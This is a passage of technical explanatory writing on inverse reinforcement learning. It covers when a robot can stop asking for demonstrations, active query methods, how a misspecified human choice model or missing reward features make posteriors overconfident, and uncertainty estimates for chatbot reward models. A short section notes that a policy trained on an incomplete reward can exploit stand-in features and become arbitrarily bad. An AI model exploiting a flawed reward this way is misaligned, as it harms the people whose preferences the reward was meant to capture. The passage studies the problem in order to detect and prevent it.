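Here the robot stops when a lower quantile of the improvement, for example the 5th percentile, exceeds the threshold. This ratio needs more care because adding a constant to both policies' values can change its size and sign. If the baseline is worth −10 and the new policy −5, the formula gives −50%, although the new policy is better. Adding 100 to both values gives an improvement of about 6%. Trinh and Brown also give a general form of the criterion that allows a different denominator.

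### How often the robot stopped too early

Trinh and Brown simulated a 5-by-5 grid and a driving task. The robot received demonstrations one state-action pair at a time and followed the optimal policy for the MAP reward. With either criterion, the bound held in at least 95% of the simulated worlds when the robot stopped. The robot can stop too early only if the bound fails, so it stopped too early in at most 5% of worlds.

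A correct posterior should give about this rate, because whenever the robot stops, the posterior probability that its loss exceeds the threshold is at most 5%, however many times it has checked. The simulated demonstrators were optimal, which matches the assumption in the likelihood, so the result mostly confirms that the calculation works.

For percent improvement, the more common error was the opposite one, in which the robot kept asking for demonstrations when its policy was already good enough. This happened often with demanding thresholds.

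Repeated checking weakens the allowance for sampling error. Suppose the true 95th percentile of loss stays just above the threshold for 20 checks, and each check has a 5% chance of underestimating it. If the errors are independent, the robot has a 64% chance of stopping too early. Running a fresh, longer chain before accepting a decision to stop would remove most of this problem.

Trinh and Brown also tried a simpler rule, which stops when the learned policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. It needed few demonstrations, but the share of worlds where it produced a fully optimal policy was low and erratic. A policy can stay the same because the recent demonstrations were uninformative.

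For a later version of the work, 11 people recruited from a university campus taught a simulated robot. The researchers compared the normalised-loss rule, with a threshold of 0.3, against the unchanged-policy rule and a rule that tests the policy on held-out demonstrations. Participants did not know which rule was running and rated each final policy from 1 to 5.

| Stopping rule | Grid: share of states demonstrated | Grid: rating | Driving: share of states demonstrated | Driving: rating |
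|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised loss | 0.22 | 4.31 | 0.25 | 4.15 |
| Unchanged policy | 0.45 | 3.47 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Held-out demonstrations | 0.64 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The normalised-loss rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than it did in simulation, perhaps because people chose informative examples while the simulator chose random ones.

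On average, 14% of participants' demonstrations on the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. Trinh and Brown take the results as evidence that the method tolerates such mistakes. The ratings support this only indirectly, because a person can be satisfied with a policy whose true loss is above the threshold. A threshold of 0.3 is also lenient, since it lets the robot fall short of optimal behaviour by almost a third of the difference between optimal and random behaviour.

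### Asking where the loss could be largest

So far the person has decided what to demonstrate. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot choose. Someone who puts a vase in the middle of a table may want it in the middle, or anywhere on the table, or near a particular cup. A new arrangement of objects can separate these explanations if the robot asks about the right one. Their method, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

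1. Sample rewards from the posterior and find the optimal policy for the MAP reward.
2. For each state, compute how much this policy would lose under each sampled reward if it started there.
3. Ask the person what to do in the state where the 95th percentile of loss is largest.
4. Add the answer to the data and repeat, stopping when the largest of these percentiles is below ε.

The stopping rule is stricter than one based on average loss over the starting states, because the learner keeps requesting demonstrations if even one state is risky.

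Earlier methods requested demonstrations from the states where the person's action was most uncertain. Brown and colleagues show why this can waste requests. In one of their grids, every route from the squares on the right has to cross a blue square. The robot doesn't know how bad blue is, so an uncertainty-based method requests two demonstrations from the squares on the right. ActiveVaR requests one there and then one from a square next to a yellow square, which the robot could avoid if it knew that yellow was bad.

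On 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced loss faster than the uncertainty-based method and random questions. Random questions were nearly as good in some tests where almost any state was informative. In a grid with a barrier and few informative states, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

The robot can also perform a short trajectory and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts. For these queries, a method based on information gain learned more per question than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds per iteration, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

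Brown and colleagues also taught a robot to place a vase and a spoon on a crowded table. The robot generated 50 possible arrangements and requested a demonstration for the one with the largest 95th percentile of placement error. Over 100 simulated trials, this led to smaller errors than choosing arrangements at random, and the bound stayed above the actual worst error. The stopping threshold is a distance on the table, which a person can choose without knowing about reward functions.

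Trinh and Brown used the same kind of query with their own two stopping rules. The queries reduced the share of states that needed demonstrations by about 13% under both rules.

### When the mistake lies further along

ActiveVaR measures the loss from everything that happens after a state, so it can request a demonstration at the wrong state. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. In the first, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. In the second, one action earns 10 and the other −10, and both end the episode. The robot knows these amounts but not which action earns which.

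With γ = 0.9, the 90th percentile of loss is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state and 20 from the second. ActiveVaR therefore asks about the first, even though most of the risk there comes from the choice the robot makes one step later, in the second state. If the robot is equally likely to start in either state, its expected loss is 10.5. Learning the right action in the first state reduces this to 9.5, while learning the right action in the second reduces it to 1.

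The example depends on the person answering with a single action, since a full demonstration from the first state would have shown both choices. Bajgar and colleagues still regard ActiveVaR as a strong method, and it roughly matched their own method on 8-by-8 grids where the robot could start anywhere.

A 2023 method by Kweon, Hwang and Park fails more seriously. It requests demonstrations from states where the expert's predicted actions are most random. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational expert acts at random there, and the method never stopped requesting demonstrations from the jail. Bajgar and colleagues' own methods found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 versions of the grid.

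### Asking for information about regret

Bajgar and colleagues aim for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its loss is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Equivalently, the 1 − δ quantile of the loss must be below ε, so δ = 0.05 corresponds to the 95th percentile.

To avoid the two-state problem, they separate the loss from each decision. The immediate regret of policy π in state s is

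V*_R(s) − Q*_R(s, π(s))

or the value given up by taking the policy's action once and acting perfectly afterwards. In the two-state example, a wrong action costs 4 in the first state and 20 in the second. If the immediate regret is at most (1 − γ)ε everywhere, the total loss is at most (1 − γ)ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε.

PAC-EIG compares the policy's action in each state with every alternative and gives each comparison one of three labels. The policy's action is "correct" if the alternative is no better, "approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than (1 − γ)ε, and "not correct" otherwise. The method then requests the demonstration with the largest expected information gain (EIG) about these labels. To estimate the gain, it simulates the expert's answers under many posterior samples and measures how strongly the answers depend on the labels.

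Asking for information about the total loss would not work. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and two others earn 50 and −100, but the robot does not know which is which. A robot that maximises expected return picks the safe action and loses exactly 50 in either case. Because this loss is already certain, no question can give information about it, even though one question could show the robot how to earn 50 more.

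### The three-step proof

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG reaches its target after a finite expected number of queries, the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with a noisy expert. One example has 100 states, 4 actions, β = 4, ε = δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. While learning, the robot takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state.

First, suppose no policy meets the target yet. The robot's policy then loses at least 0.1 with probability above 0.1. Under every reward where this happens, its choice of action in some state is worse than the best action by at least (1 − γ)ε = 0.01. There are 100 states, so in at least one of them the probability of such a mistake is at least 0.1/100 = 0.001.

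Second, an answer in that state must be informative. The robot's action has at least a 1/4 chance of being the best, because it is the likeliest of four. Some alternative has at least a 1/3,000 chance of being better by 0.01 or more. The expert would answer differently in these two cases, so the expected information gain is at least

δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / ( 4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This comes to 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It is tiny because an expert with β = 4 is only 4% more likely to choose an action that is better by 0.01.

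Third, the total uncertainty is finite. Across all the policies the robot might follow, there are |S||A|(|A| − 1) = 1,200 labels with three possible values each, so their entropy is at most 1,200 × log 3 = 1,318 nats. Dividing this by the minimum gain per query bounds the expected number of queries:

4 log(3) |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / ( δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² ) ≈ 1.5 trillion

At one answer per second, the expert would finish in about 47,000 years.

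### What a bound of 1.5 trillion is good for

Bajgar and colleagues tested queries for single actions on 10-by-10 grids with random rewards, five actions, β = 4 and two possible starting squares. A variant of PAC-EIG that weights each state's regret by how often the policy visits it reached the target of ε = δ = 0.1 by the 50th query, with a true loss of zero. The theorem's bound for these grids is about 9 trillion queries. Plain PAC-EIG, the version the theorem covers, did only about as well as ActiveVaR. The weighting helped because, with two starting squares, much of the grid has little effect on the policy's performance.

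The bound is loose because it assumes the least informative answer at every step. Even for a perfect expert (β → ∞), the bound is 2.3 billion queries, although asking that expert once in each of the 100 states would reveal an optimal policy.

A practitioner therefore can't use the theorem to plan a budget or decide when to stop. It does guarantee that the method won't get stuck as in the jail example, and it gives some idea of which problems might be harder. The bound grows with the square of the number of states, roughly the seventh power of the number of actions and, for small ε, 1/ε², though actual query counts may grow much more slowly.

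The theorem also requires strong assumptions. The states and actions must be finite, the robot must know the transition probabilities and the expert's β, and the expert must follow the Boltzmann-rational choice model. The true reward must be a draw from the prior, since the expected number of queries is an average over such draws. The proof uses the exact posterior, which the experiments approximate with MCMC. If the expert does not follow the Boltzmann-rational model, the theorem does not guarantee that the queries will end or that the final policy will be good.

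### Choosing the environment for the next demonstration

A robot can also ask for a demonstration under different conditions, for example with a heavier object or on a wet road. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses from a fixed list of environments. An environment is informative if a small change in the reward weights would visibly change the expert's behaviour there. The method first goes through the list to get a rough estimate of the weights, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information.

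They prove that, after this warm-up, the loss in every listed environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are listed. In an unlisted environment, part of the loss may never disappear, because some aspects of the reward may not have affected behaviour in any listed environment.

This coverage guarantee holds with high probability over repeated sets of demonstrations and needs no prior. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's β is known. If the expert departs from the model, the bound grows in proportion to how suboptimal the expert is. The required length of the warm-up depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the budget for it.

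In a test with 100 random mazes, the method for choosing demonstrations needed 20 of them without a warm-up to do as well as 100 taken from the mazes in turn. With the warm-up, it took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The method often chose mazes whose goals the expert couldn't reach. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that the other squares were all worth the same.

### How overconfidence leads to stopping too early

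Under all the Bayesian stopping rules above, the robot stops asking questions when the posterior is narrow enough. If the posterior is narrower than it should be, the robot stops before it gets the data that would have corrected its mistake.

The earlier choice between A and B shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an analyst watches a person choose repeatedly and stops when one option has a posterior probability of at least 0.95 of being the better one, so that the 95th percentile of loss for always taking it is zero. If the analyst assumes β = 1, this happens once the person has chosen one option three more times than the other.

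| Actual β | Assumed β | Lead needed to stop | Average number of choices seen | Wrong option selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 15 | 136 | 5% |

An analyst who overestimates β, the person's reliability, stops after about 9 choices instead of 136 and is wrong seven times as often. With a stopping rule, β affects the analyst's confidence and also determines how much data the analyst collects. If the analyst had decided in advance to watch 136 choices, the wrong β would have exaggerated the confidence but left the same option in the lead.

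An inaccurate approximation has the same effect. The width of a posterior typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so an approximation that is half as wide as it should be reaches a given threshold with about a quarter of the data it should need. Active queries can make this worse, because a robot that is wrongly certain about a state has no reason to ask about it. Bajgar and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimates from AVRIL, a fast variational method, were too unreliable for choosing queries. QVIRL's estimates were accurate enough on small grids.

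The precautions that help a single bound also help a stopping rule. The analyst can calibrate β beforehand, as Trinh and Brown suggest, or use the largest bound across several plausible values of β. In the example, if those values had included β = 0.2, the analyst would have kept watching until one option was 15 choices ahead.

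## Testing for a wrong choice model or a missing reward feature

Trying several values of β protects a stopping rule against only one kind of error in the choice model. People also plan badly, overlook options and care about things that the reward features leave out, so sometimes no reward function in the class describes their behavior. Bayes' rule still divides a total probability of 1 among the candidates, and nearly all of it goes to the one that predicts the data best, even if it predicts them poorly. The posterior can therefore be as narrow as a correct one.

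### How a posterior becomes certain of a wrong hypothesis

In the earlier choice between A and B, with β = 1 and two equally likely reward functions, the person should choose A 73% of the time if A is better and 27% of the time if B is better. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by e, and each choice of B divides them by e. If the person chooses A 60 times in 100, the final odds that A is better are e²⁰, or about 485 million to one.

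Yet the winning hypothesis fits the data badly. It predicts 73 choices of A with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the observed count of 60 is about three standard deviations too low. If the hypothesis were true, a count of 60 or fewer would occur about three times in 1,000.

The odds are so high because they only compare the two hypotheses with each other. The KL divergence between the person's actual choice rate and the predicted one is 0.04 nats for the first hypothesis and 0.24 for the second, so each choice adds 0.2 on average to the logarithm of the odds, or 20 after 100 choices. More generally, with independent choices and any finite list of hypotheses, the law of large numbers implies that the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence as data accumulate, even if that divergence is large. This is also how Brown and Niekum's bound could get tighter at β = 50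 while often falling below the true loss.

For the policy "always take A", even the 99.9999th percentile of loss is now zero. Whether the true loss is zero depends on why the person chose B 40 times. Suppose A is a slow lift and B a quick one. One nurse mildly prefers the slow lift for every patient but is careless, with an actual β of 0.41. "Always take A" has zero loss for this nurse. Another nurse uses the slow lift for all 60 frail patients and the quick lift for all 40 sturdy ones. If the reward class has no feature for frailty, the posterior is the same for both nurses, but a robot that learns "always take A" from the second nurse would use the wrong lift on 40% of patients.

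### Comparing the data with simulated data

A posterior predictive check measures how well the model fits in absolute terms:

1. Draw a reward function from the posterior.
2. Simulate as many choices as the person made, in the same states, with the assumed choice model.
3. Compute a summary of the simulated choices, such as how often A was chosen.
4. Repeat many times and see whether the real data's summary would be unusual among the simulated ones.

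Both nurses fail this check. The analyst might respond by fitting β as well, which gives 0.41 and reduces the odds to 1.5²⁰, about 3,300 to one. The predicted count then matches the observed count exactly, but under the model the second nurse is still careless. The problem shows up in a different summary, the share of frail patients for whom the second nurse chose the slow lift, which is 100% in the data but 60% under the model. The analyst can compute this share only if someone recorded which patients were frail, even though frailty isn't in the reward class.

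Other summaries test the choice model itself. Brown and Niekum's simulated demonstrator, who sometimes acted at random, erred equally often however much a mistake lowered its return. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with the same error rate in states where a mistake lowers return by 0.5 would err in only 1% of states where a mistake lowers it by 1. Counting small and large mistakes separately would distinguish the two demonstrators, but the overall error rate might not.

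### Which errors each choice model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far people can depart from a choice model before the inferred reward goes wrong. They assume unlimited data. The analyst's model f turns a reward function into a policy, while the person actually follows a different rule g. The analyst therefore ends up with a reward R_h that satisfies

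f(R_h) = g(R*)

where R* is the true reward. The model tolerates the error if R_h is equivalent to R* whatever R* is. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order, which is a stronger requirement.

| Assumed model | When it gives the right optimal policies | When it gives the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
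| Boltzmann-rational | The person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Optimal | Only if the person is optimal and sometimes takes every optimal action | No guarantee, even if the person is optimal |
| Entropy-based (a bonus for unpredictability) | No simple description | The person follows this model, with any size of bonus |

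So the Boltzmann model is much more robust than the optimality model, at least for finding the best policy. But a performance bound also depends on how much worse the other choices are. Suppose A is worth 1, B 0.9 and C 0, and a person chooses A 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, we would correctly infer that A is best, but also that B and C are equally bad, when choosing C loses ten times as much as choosing B. A bound on the loss of a policy that sometimes chooses C could therefore be far too low.

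The Boltzmann model's tolerance is a drawback when the reward class is unrestricted. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that takes every action with positive probability is the softmax of some set of action values, and that any set of action values corresponds to some reward. With enough data from one environment, some reward function will therefore reproduce the person's choice frequencies exactly, however the person really chooses, so a predictive check on those frequencies can't fail. If the reward is limited to six feature weights, the check can fail because six weights can't reproduce every pattern of behaviour.

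None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even if the analyst only wants to recover the optimal policies. This is a problem because analysts usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

### When a small error reverses the ranking

In their later work on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate showed that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although in 2023 they had expected it to produce one. They measured the distance between two rewards by removing everything that potential shaping and redistribution can change, scaling what is left to length 1, and halving the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and about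 0.5 means that they are unrelated. For any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, there are true rewards for which the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away or more.

A person with a discount factor of 0.9 can go straight to a goal for a reward of 1, or take a detour with rewards of −90 at the first step and 100 at the second. The detour is worth −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the person tends to go straight. A second person whose rewards for the detour are both 0 would behave in exactly the same way, so a robot could not tell the two people apart however many of these choices it observed. If the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.95, the detour is worth 5 under the first person's reward, which makes it the best route, but it is still worth 0 under the second person's.

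An error of 0.05 produces a difference of 5 only when rewards are about 100. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the values that the two discount factors give the detour differ by at most 0.05. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores scale, so it does not reflect this. For a bound on absolute loss with normalised weights, a slightly wrong discount factor may therefore do little harm in a short task, but it can do a lot in a long one, since a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9 and 20 with 0.95. Small rewards do not limit the harm for a bound on normalised loss, like Trinh and Brown's. In the detour example, going straight has a normalised loss of 2 under the first person's reward, twice that of a random policy, and scaling down all the rewards doesn't change this.

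Skalse and Abate's example for transition probabilities is a grid with a slippery floor, where an attempt to move right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One person gets a reward of 1 for any of these outcomes, and another gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both get 1 on average, so both try to go right. An analyst who believes the floor isn't slippery can't tell these people apart, even though moving right on such a floor would give the first person 1 and the second −1.

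A small change in the observed behaviour can cause the same trouble. If β is 1, the person chooses A 50.25% of the time when A is worth 0.01 more than B, and 49.75% of the time when B is worth 0.01 more. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the ranking, and any finite sample contains errors of that kind. Skalse and Abate concede that rewards so close to zero are unlikely. But setting a minimum size for the reward doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour. The absolute loss in this example is again only 0.01, so the result is more worrying for someone who wants to know what a person values than for someone who wants to bound a loss.

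### Conditions that keep small errors small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Statisticians had already found that the sensitivity of Bayesian inference to model errors depends on how one measures those errors. Hong and colleagues cite two such results. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) showed that two similar models can lead a Bayesian to opposite conclusions, and Sprungk (2020) proved that inference is stable under a different measure of similarity.

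Hong and colleagues study the single best-fitting reward rather than a posterior. They first prove that, in tasks with continuous actions, for any set of demonstrations there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof uses a person who behaves oddly only at the exact actions in the data, which would be a remarkable coincidence in practice.

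Their positive result excludes such people by assuming that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters θ. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. They also assume that only one reward fits best. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) · E[ KL(actual choices, predicted choices) ]

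where c measures how strongly curved the log-probabilities are, and the average is over the states that the person visits. If the choice model becomes more accurate, the limit on the reward error falls in proportion.

The constant can be large enough to make the bound uninformative. In the example of the careless nurse, an analyst who considers every difference in value between 0 and 1 and assumes a β of 1 infers a difference of 0.41. The true difference is 1, so the squared error is 0.35. Here c is 0.039 and the divergence is 0.04, so the theorem allows a squared error of up to 2.0, although no squared error in this range could exceed 1. Hong and colleagues' limits for specific biases can be even looser. For four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, they allow a divergence of up to 8.9 nats, whereas guessing uniformly among the four actions gives a divergence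 of at most 1.4 nats.

Experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that typical errors are much smaller. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or were too impatient, and the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the choice model. Ten people also played a spacecraft-landing game and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these players and used it as the true human model. The reward error fell as they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy.

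Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad. Such a class can't contain two different rewards that produce the same behaviour, like the pair in the detour example. Most of the disagreement arises because Skalse and Abate allow all rewards, including every such pair. They also object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward, that nobody has established when log-concavity holds, and that rewards with close parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. But they agree that a restricted reward class might avoid their negative results, provided it contains the true reward.

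A short list of features therefore makes the inferred reward less sensitive to errors in the choice model, but more likely to omit something the person cares about.

### Noticing that no reward fits

A robot can sometimes detect a missing feature from how erratic the person seems. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) had a robot arm infer β together with the reward. If some reward in the class explains the person's behaviour, β is high for that reward. If none does, the behaviour looks random under all of them, so β is low for every reward in the class.

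In an experiment by Bobu and colleagues, twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people were asked to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to infer the correct weights and a high β. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the posterior spread across all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β. A robot that infers such a low β can stop and ask for help, or keep its previous beliefs.

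An earlier version of the method, from Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, handles corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot has to respond immediately, so it estimates β with a formula:

β̂ = k / ( 2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) )

Here u is the person's push, k is its number of dimensions, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. Suppose height is the robot's only feature and someone pushes it in two dimensions, 3 units sideways and 1 unit down. Then u* is a push of 1 unit straight down, so β̂ = 2/(2 × (10 − 1)) = 0.11. If the person had pushed only 0.1 units sideways and still 1 unit down, β̂ would be 100. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that one of its features explains the push, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The lower this probability,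 the less the robot changes its weights.

In a user study, 12 people corrected the robot arm in four tasks. In two tasks, the robot lacked the feature that needed correcting, and the method left its behaviour significantly closer to the target than a method with a fixed β did. The methods did about equally well in the other two tasks. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the method, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

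A low β can have other causes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong choice model. In one example, they asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The optimal motion lowers the cup to the table immediately and then slides it along, but most people lowered it gradually. The robot had the right feature, but a single demonstration wasn't enough to identify it clearly, while all 12 together were.

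### A known feature that stands in for a missing one

A high β for the wrong reason is more worrying. Bobu and colleagues repeated the body-distance task from a different starting position, where several people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence from one of these paths that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Paths from other people that cut straight across the laptop gave a low β. Given all 12 demonstrations, the robot still judged the laptop explanation most probable, but with less confidence than when people really were protecting the laptop.

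The feeding robot that Tien, He and colleagues studied had the same problem with far more data. Almost all the training examples showed the spoon approaching from the front, where signed distance and actual distance are equal. Rewards for reducing either distance therefore predict the same answers to comparisons of these approaches, and no number of such comparisons can distinguish the two rewards. The spoon went past the mouth, where the two distances differ, only when a policy was trained on signed distance.

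Training a policy on an incomplete reward tends to break the correlations that made the reward look right. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits some relevant features can lead to an arbitrarily bad policy.

### Options the person never considered

Every choice model needs a list of the options a person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper, larger pack next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

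If the shopper sees only the expensive pack, buying it is no evidence that they prefer it. But if the robot assumes they chose between two packs, with β = 1, each purchase multiplies the odds that the expensive pack is better by e. After ten purchases, those odds are about 22,000 to one. A predictive check might reveal that the shopper is too consistent, since the model gives ten identical purchases a probability of 4%. But if the robot fits β, it will infer that the shopper is very reliable. Mistakes about which options the shopper saw can therefore raise the fitted β, although a missing reward feature usually lowers it.

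Freedman and colleagues simulated, on four grids, several kinds of error in the robot's list of the options a person was choosing from. The median effect on the robot's performance was zero for every kind, because the errors often changed the robot's beliefs too little to change the best policy. The worst errors occurred when the robot's list and the person's actual list each contained options the other lacked, and the best option was only on the robot's list. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

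Some errors cancel out on average. Suppose the person would choose the same option from either list, and the robot and the person are equally likely to have the longer list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected effect on performance is then zero, because for every pair of lists where the mistake hurts, swapping them gives a pair where it helps by the same amount. Real mistakes may not be so balanced.

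In a more realistic test, the simulated person only considered paths that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an end point. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long path through some lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered the safe path and rejected it. Its policy earned 0.67 less than it would have if the robot had known which paths the person considered, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2. Its posterior was also wider than the correct one, so an inaccurate posterior is not always overconfident.

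The easiest error to notice is that the robot's list of possible choices leaves out the one the person made. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on a safe default policy.

### Tests that can find these errors

No single test covers all of these problems, but a practitioner can combine several.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare choices and mistakes with simulated data | A wrong β; mistakes that don't depend on cost | Errors that another reward in the class can imitate |
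| Fit β and look for low values | A missing feature with no close substitute | Stand-in features; overlooked options |
| Infer the reward separately for different people, periods or types of case | Features that differ between the groups; learning; disagreement | Features that are the same in every group |
| Give people tasks with known rewards | A wrong choice model | Missing features in the real task |
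| Predict choices in an environment with different delays or dynamics | A wrong discount factor; wrong transition probabilities; stand-in features | Errors that don't affect choices in either environment |
| Ask people which options they considered | Errors in the list of options | Options that they wrongly remember considering |
| Train a policy on the inferred reward and have people judge its behaviour | Stand-in features that training exploits | Harm that the judges can't see |

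Known-reward tasks can separate the two causes of a low β that Bobu and colleagues could not. If people follow the Boltzmann model when they know the reward but look erratic in the real task, a missing feature becomes the likelier explanation. If they look erratic in both, the choice model probably needs work. Besides improving safety, a better choice model can help the analyst learn more about the reward. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which found that an irrational person can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one if the analyst knows what kind of irrationality to expect.

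The last test in the table is the most direct, but it needs to be repeated after each correction. Correcting one failure, as Brown and colleagues did in Seaquest, doesn't prevent a policy trained on the corrected reward from failing in another way.

Some errors cannot be detected from behaviour. A person who always picks the best option under a reward R acts exactly like one who always picks the worst option under −R. Skalse and Abate describe a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that generalises this problem. If an algorithm learns the reward and the choice model together from the same behaviour, and prefers simple explanations, degenerate solutions are always available to it. Ruling them out requires something besides the behaviour, such as the assumption that people mostly try to get what they want.

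An analyst also can't detect the problem in the detour example if all the person's choices come from the same environment. If data from another environment isn't available, the analyst can still recompute the bound with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95 to see how much it depends on the assumed discount factor.

A missing feature also can't be detected from data in which it never varies. If all 100 patients had been frail, the second nurse would have used the slow lift every time. The analyst would have fitted a very high β, and the model would have passed every check on those 100 lifts.

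## Applying the procedure to large neural reward models

The reward models that companies use to train chatbots are large neural networks with hundreds or thousands of unlabelled features, so a missing feature is even harder to notice than in a short list. Researchers can still compute a reward posterior for part of such a network, in some ways more easily than on a grid. It is much harder to find out whether that posterior is wide enough where it matters.

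### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model reads a prompt and writes a response. To build a reward model for it, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompts and ask annotators which response in each pair is better. They then take a copy of a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the network to give the preferred response a higher number. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring the uncertainty of these models, sets out the standard form. The score of response y to prompt x is

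r(x, y) = w·h(x, y)

where h(x, y) is the embedding, the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer, and w is the list of final weights. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model again, with β fixed at 1 and the annotators' reliability absorbed into the scale of the reward. Training maximises the probability of the annotators' choices.

Next, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, which is now the policy, so that its responses get high scores. The usual objective is

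average score − β_KL · KL(new policy ‖ original model)

The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from the original model, and β_KL sets the size of the penalty. (Most papers call it β, but it has nothing to do with how reliably people choose.)

One can treat a whole response as a single action, so there are no uncertain transitions to plan through. But there are far too many possible responses to search them all for the best one.

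### A Gaussian around the best weights

Ordinary training produces one reward function and no measure of uncertainty. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, add a posterior afterwards with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the most probable weights. They apply it only to the last layer and hold the rest of the network fixed. The steps are:

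1. For each training comparison i, subtract the embedding of the rejected response y_i⁻ from that of the preferred response y_i⁺ to get u_i = h(x_i, y_i⁺) − h(x_i, y_i⁻).
2. Find the most probable final weights ŵ, under a Gaussian prior that gives each weight a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/λ.
3. Measure how sharply the log-posterior curves at ŵ by computing the matrix H = λI + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) u_i u_iᵀ, where p_i is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice.
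4. Use the Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹ as the posterior.

If the embeddings of two new responses differ by d, their difference in reward has a mean of ŵ·d and a standard deviation of √(dᵀH⁻¹d). A comparison adds most to H when its outcome is hard to predict, and it adds nothing in directions where the embeddings of the two compared responses are the same.

Cercola and colleagues' last layer has about 512 weights, so H has about 262,000 entries. If H covered every weight in an 8-billion-weight network, it would have about 6 × 10¹⁹. The Gaussian is also a reasonable approximation for the last layer, because the log-posterior there is concave and has a single peak. It fits worst when all the comparisons involving a feature went the same way, because the true posterior then has a longer tail on one side.

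### What changes after Atari

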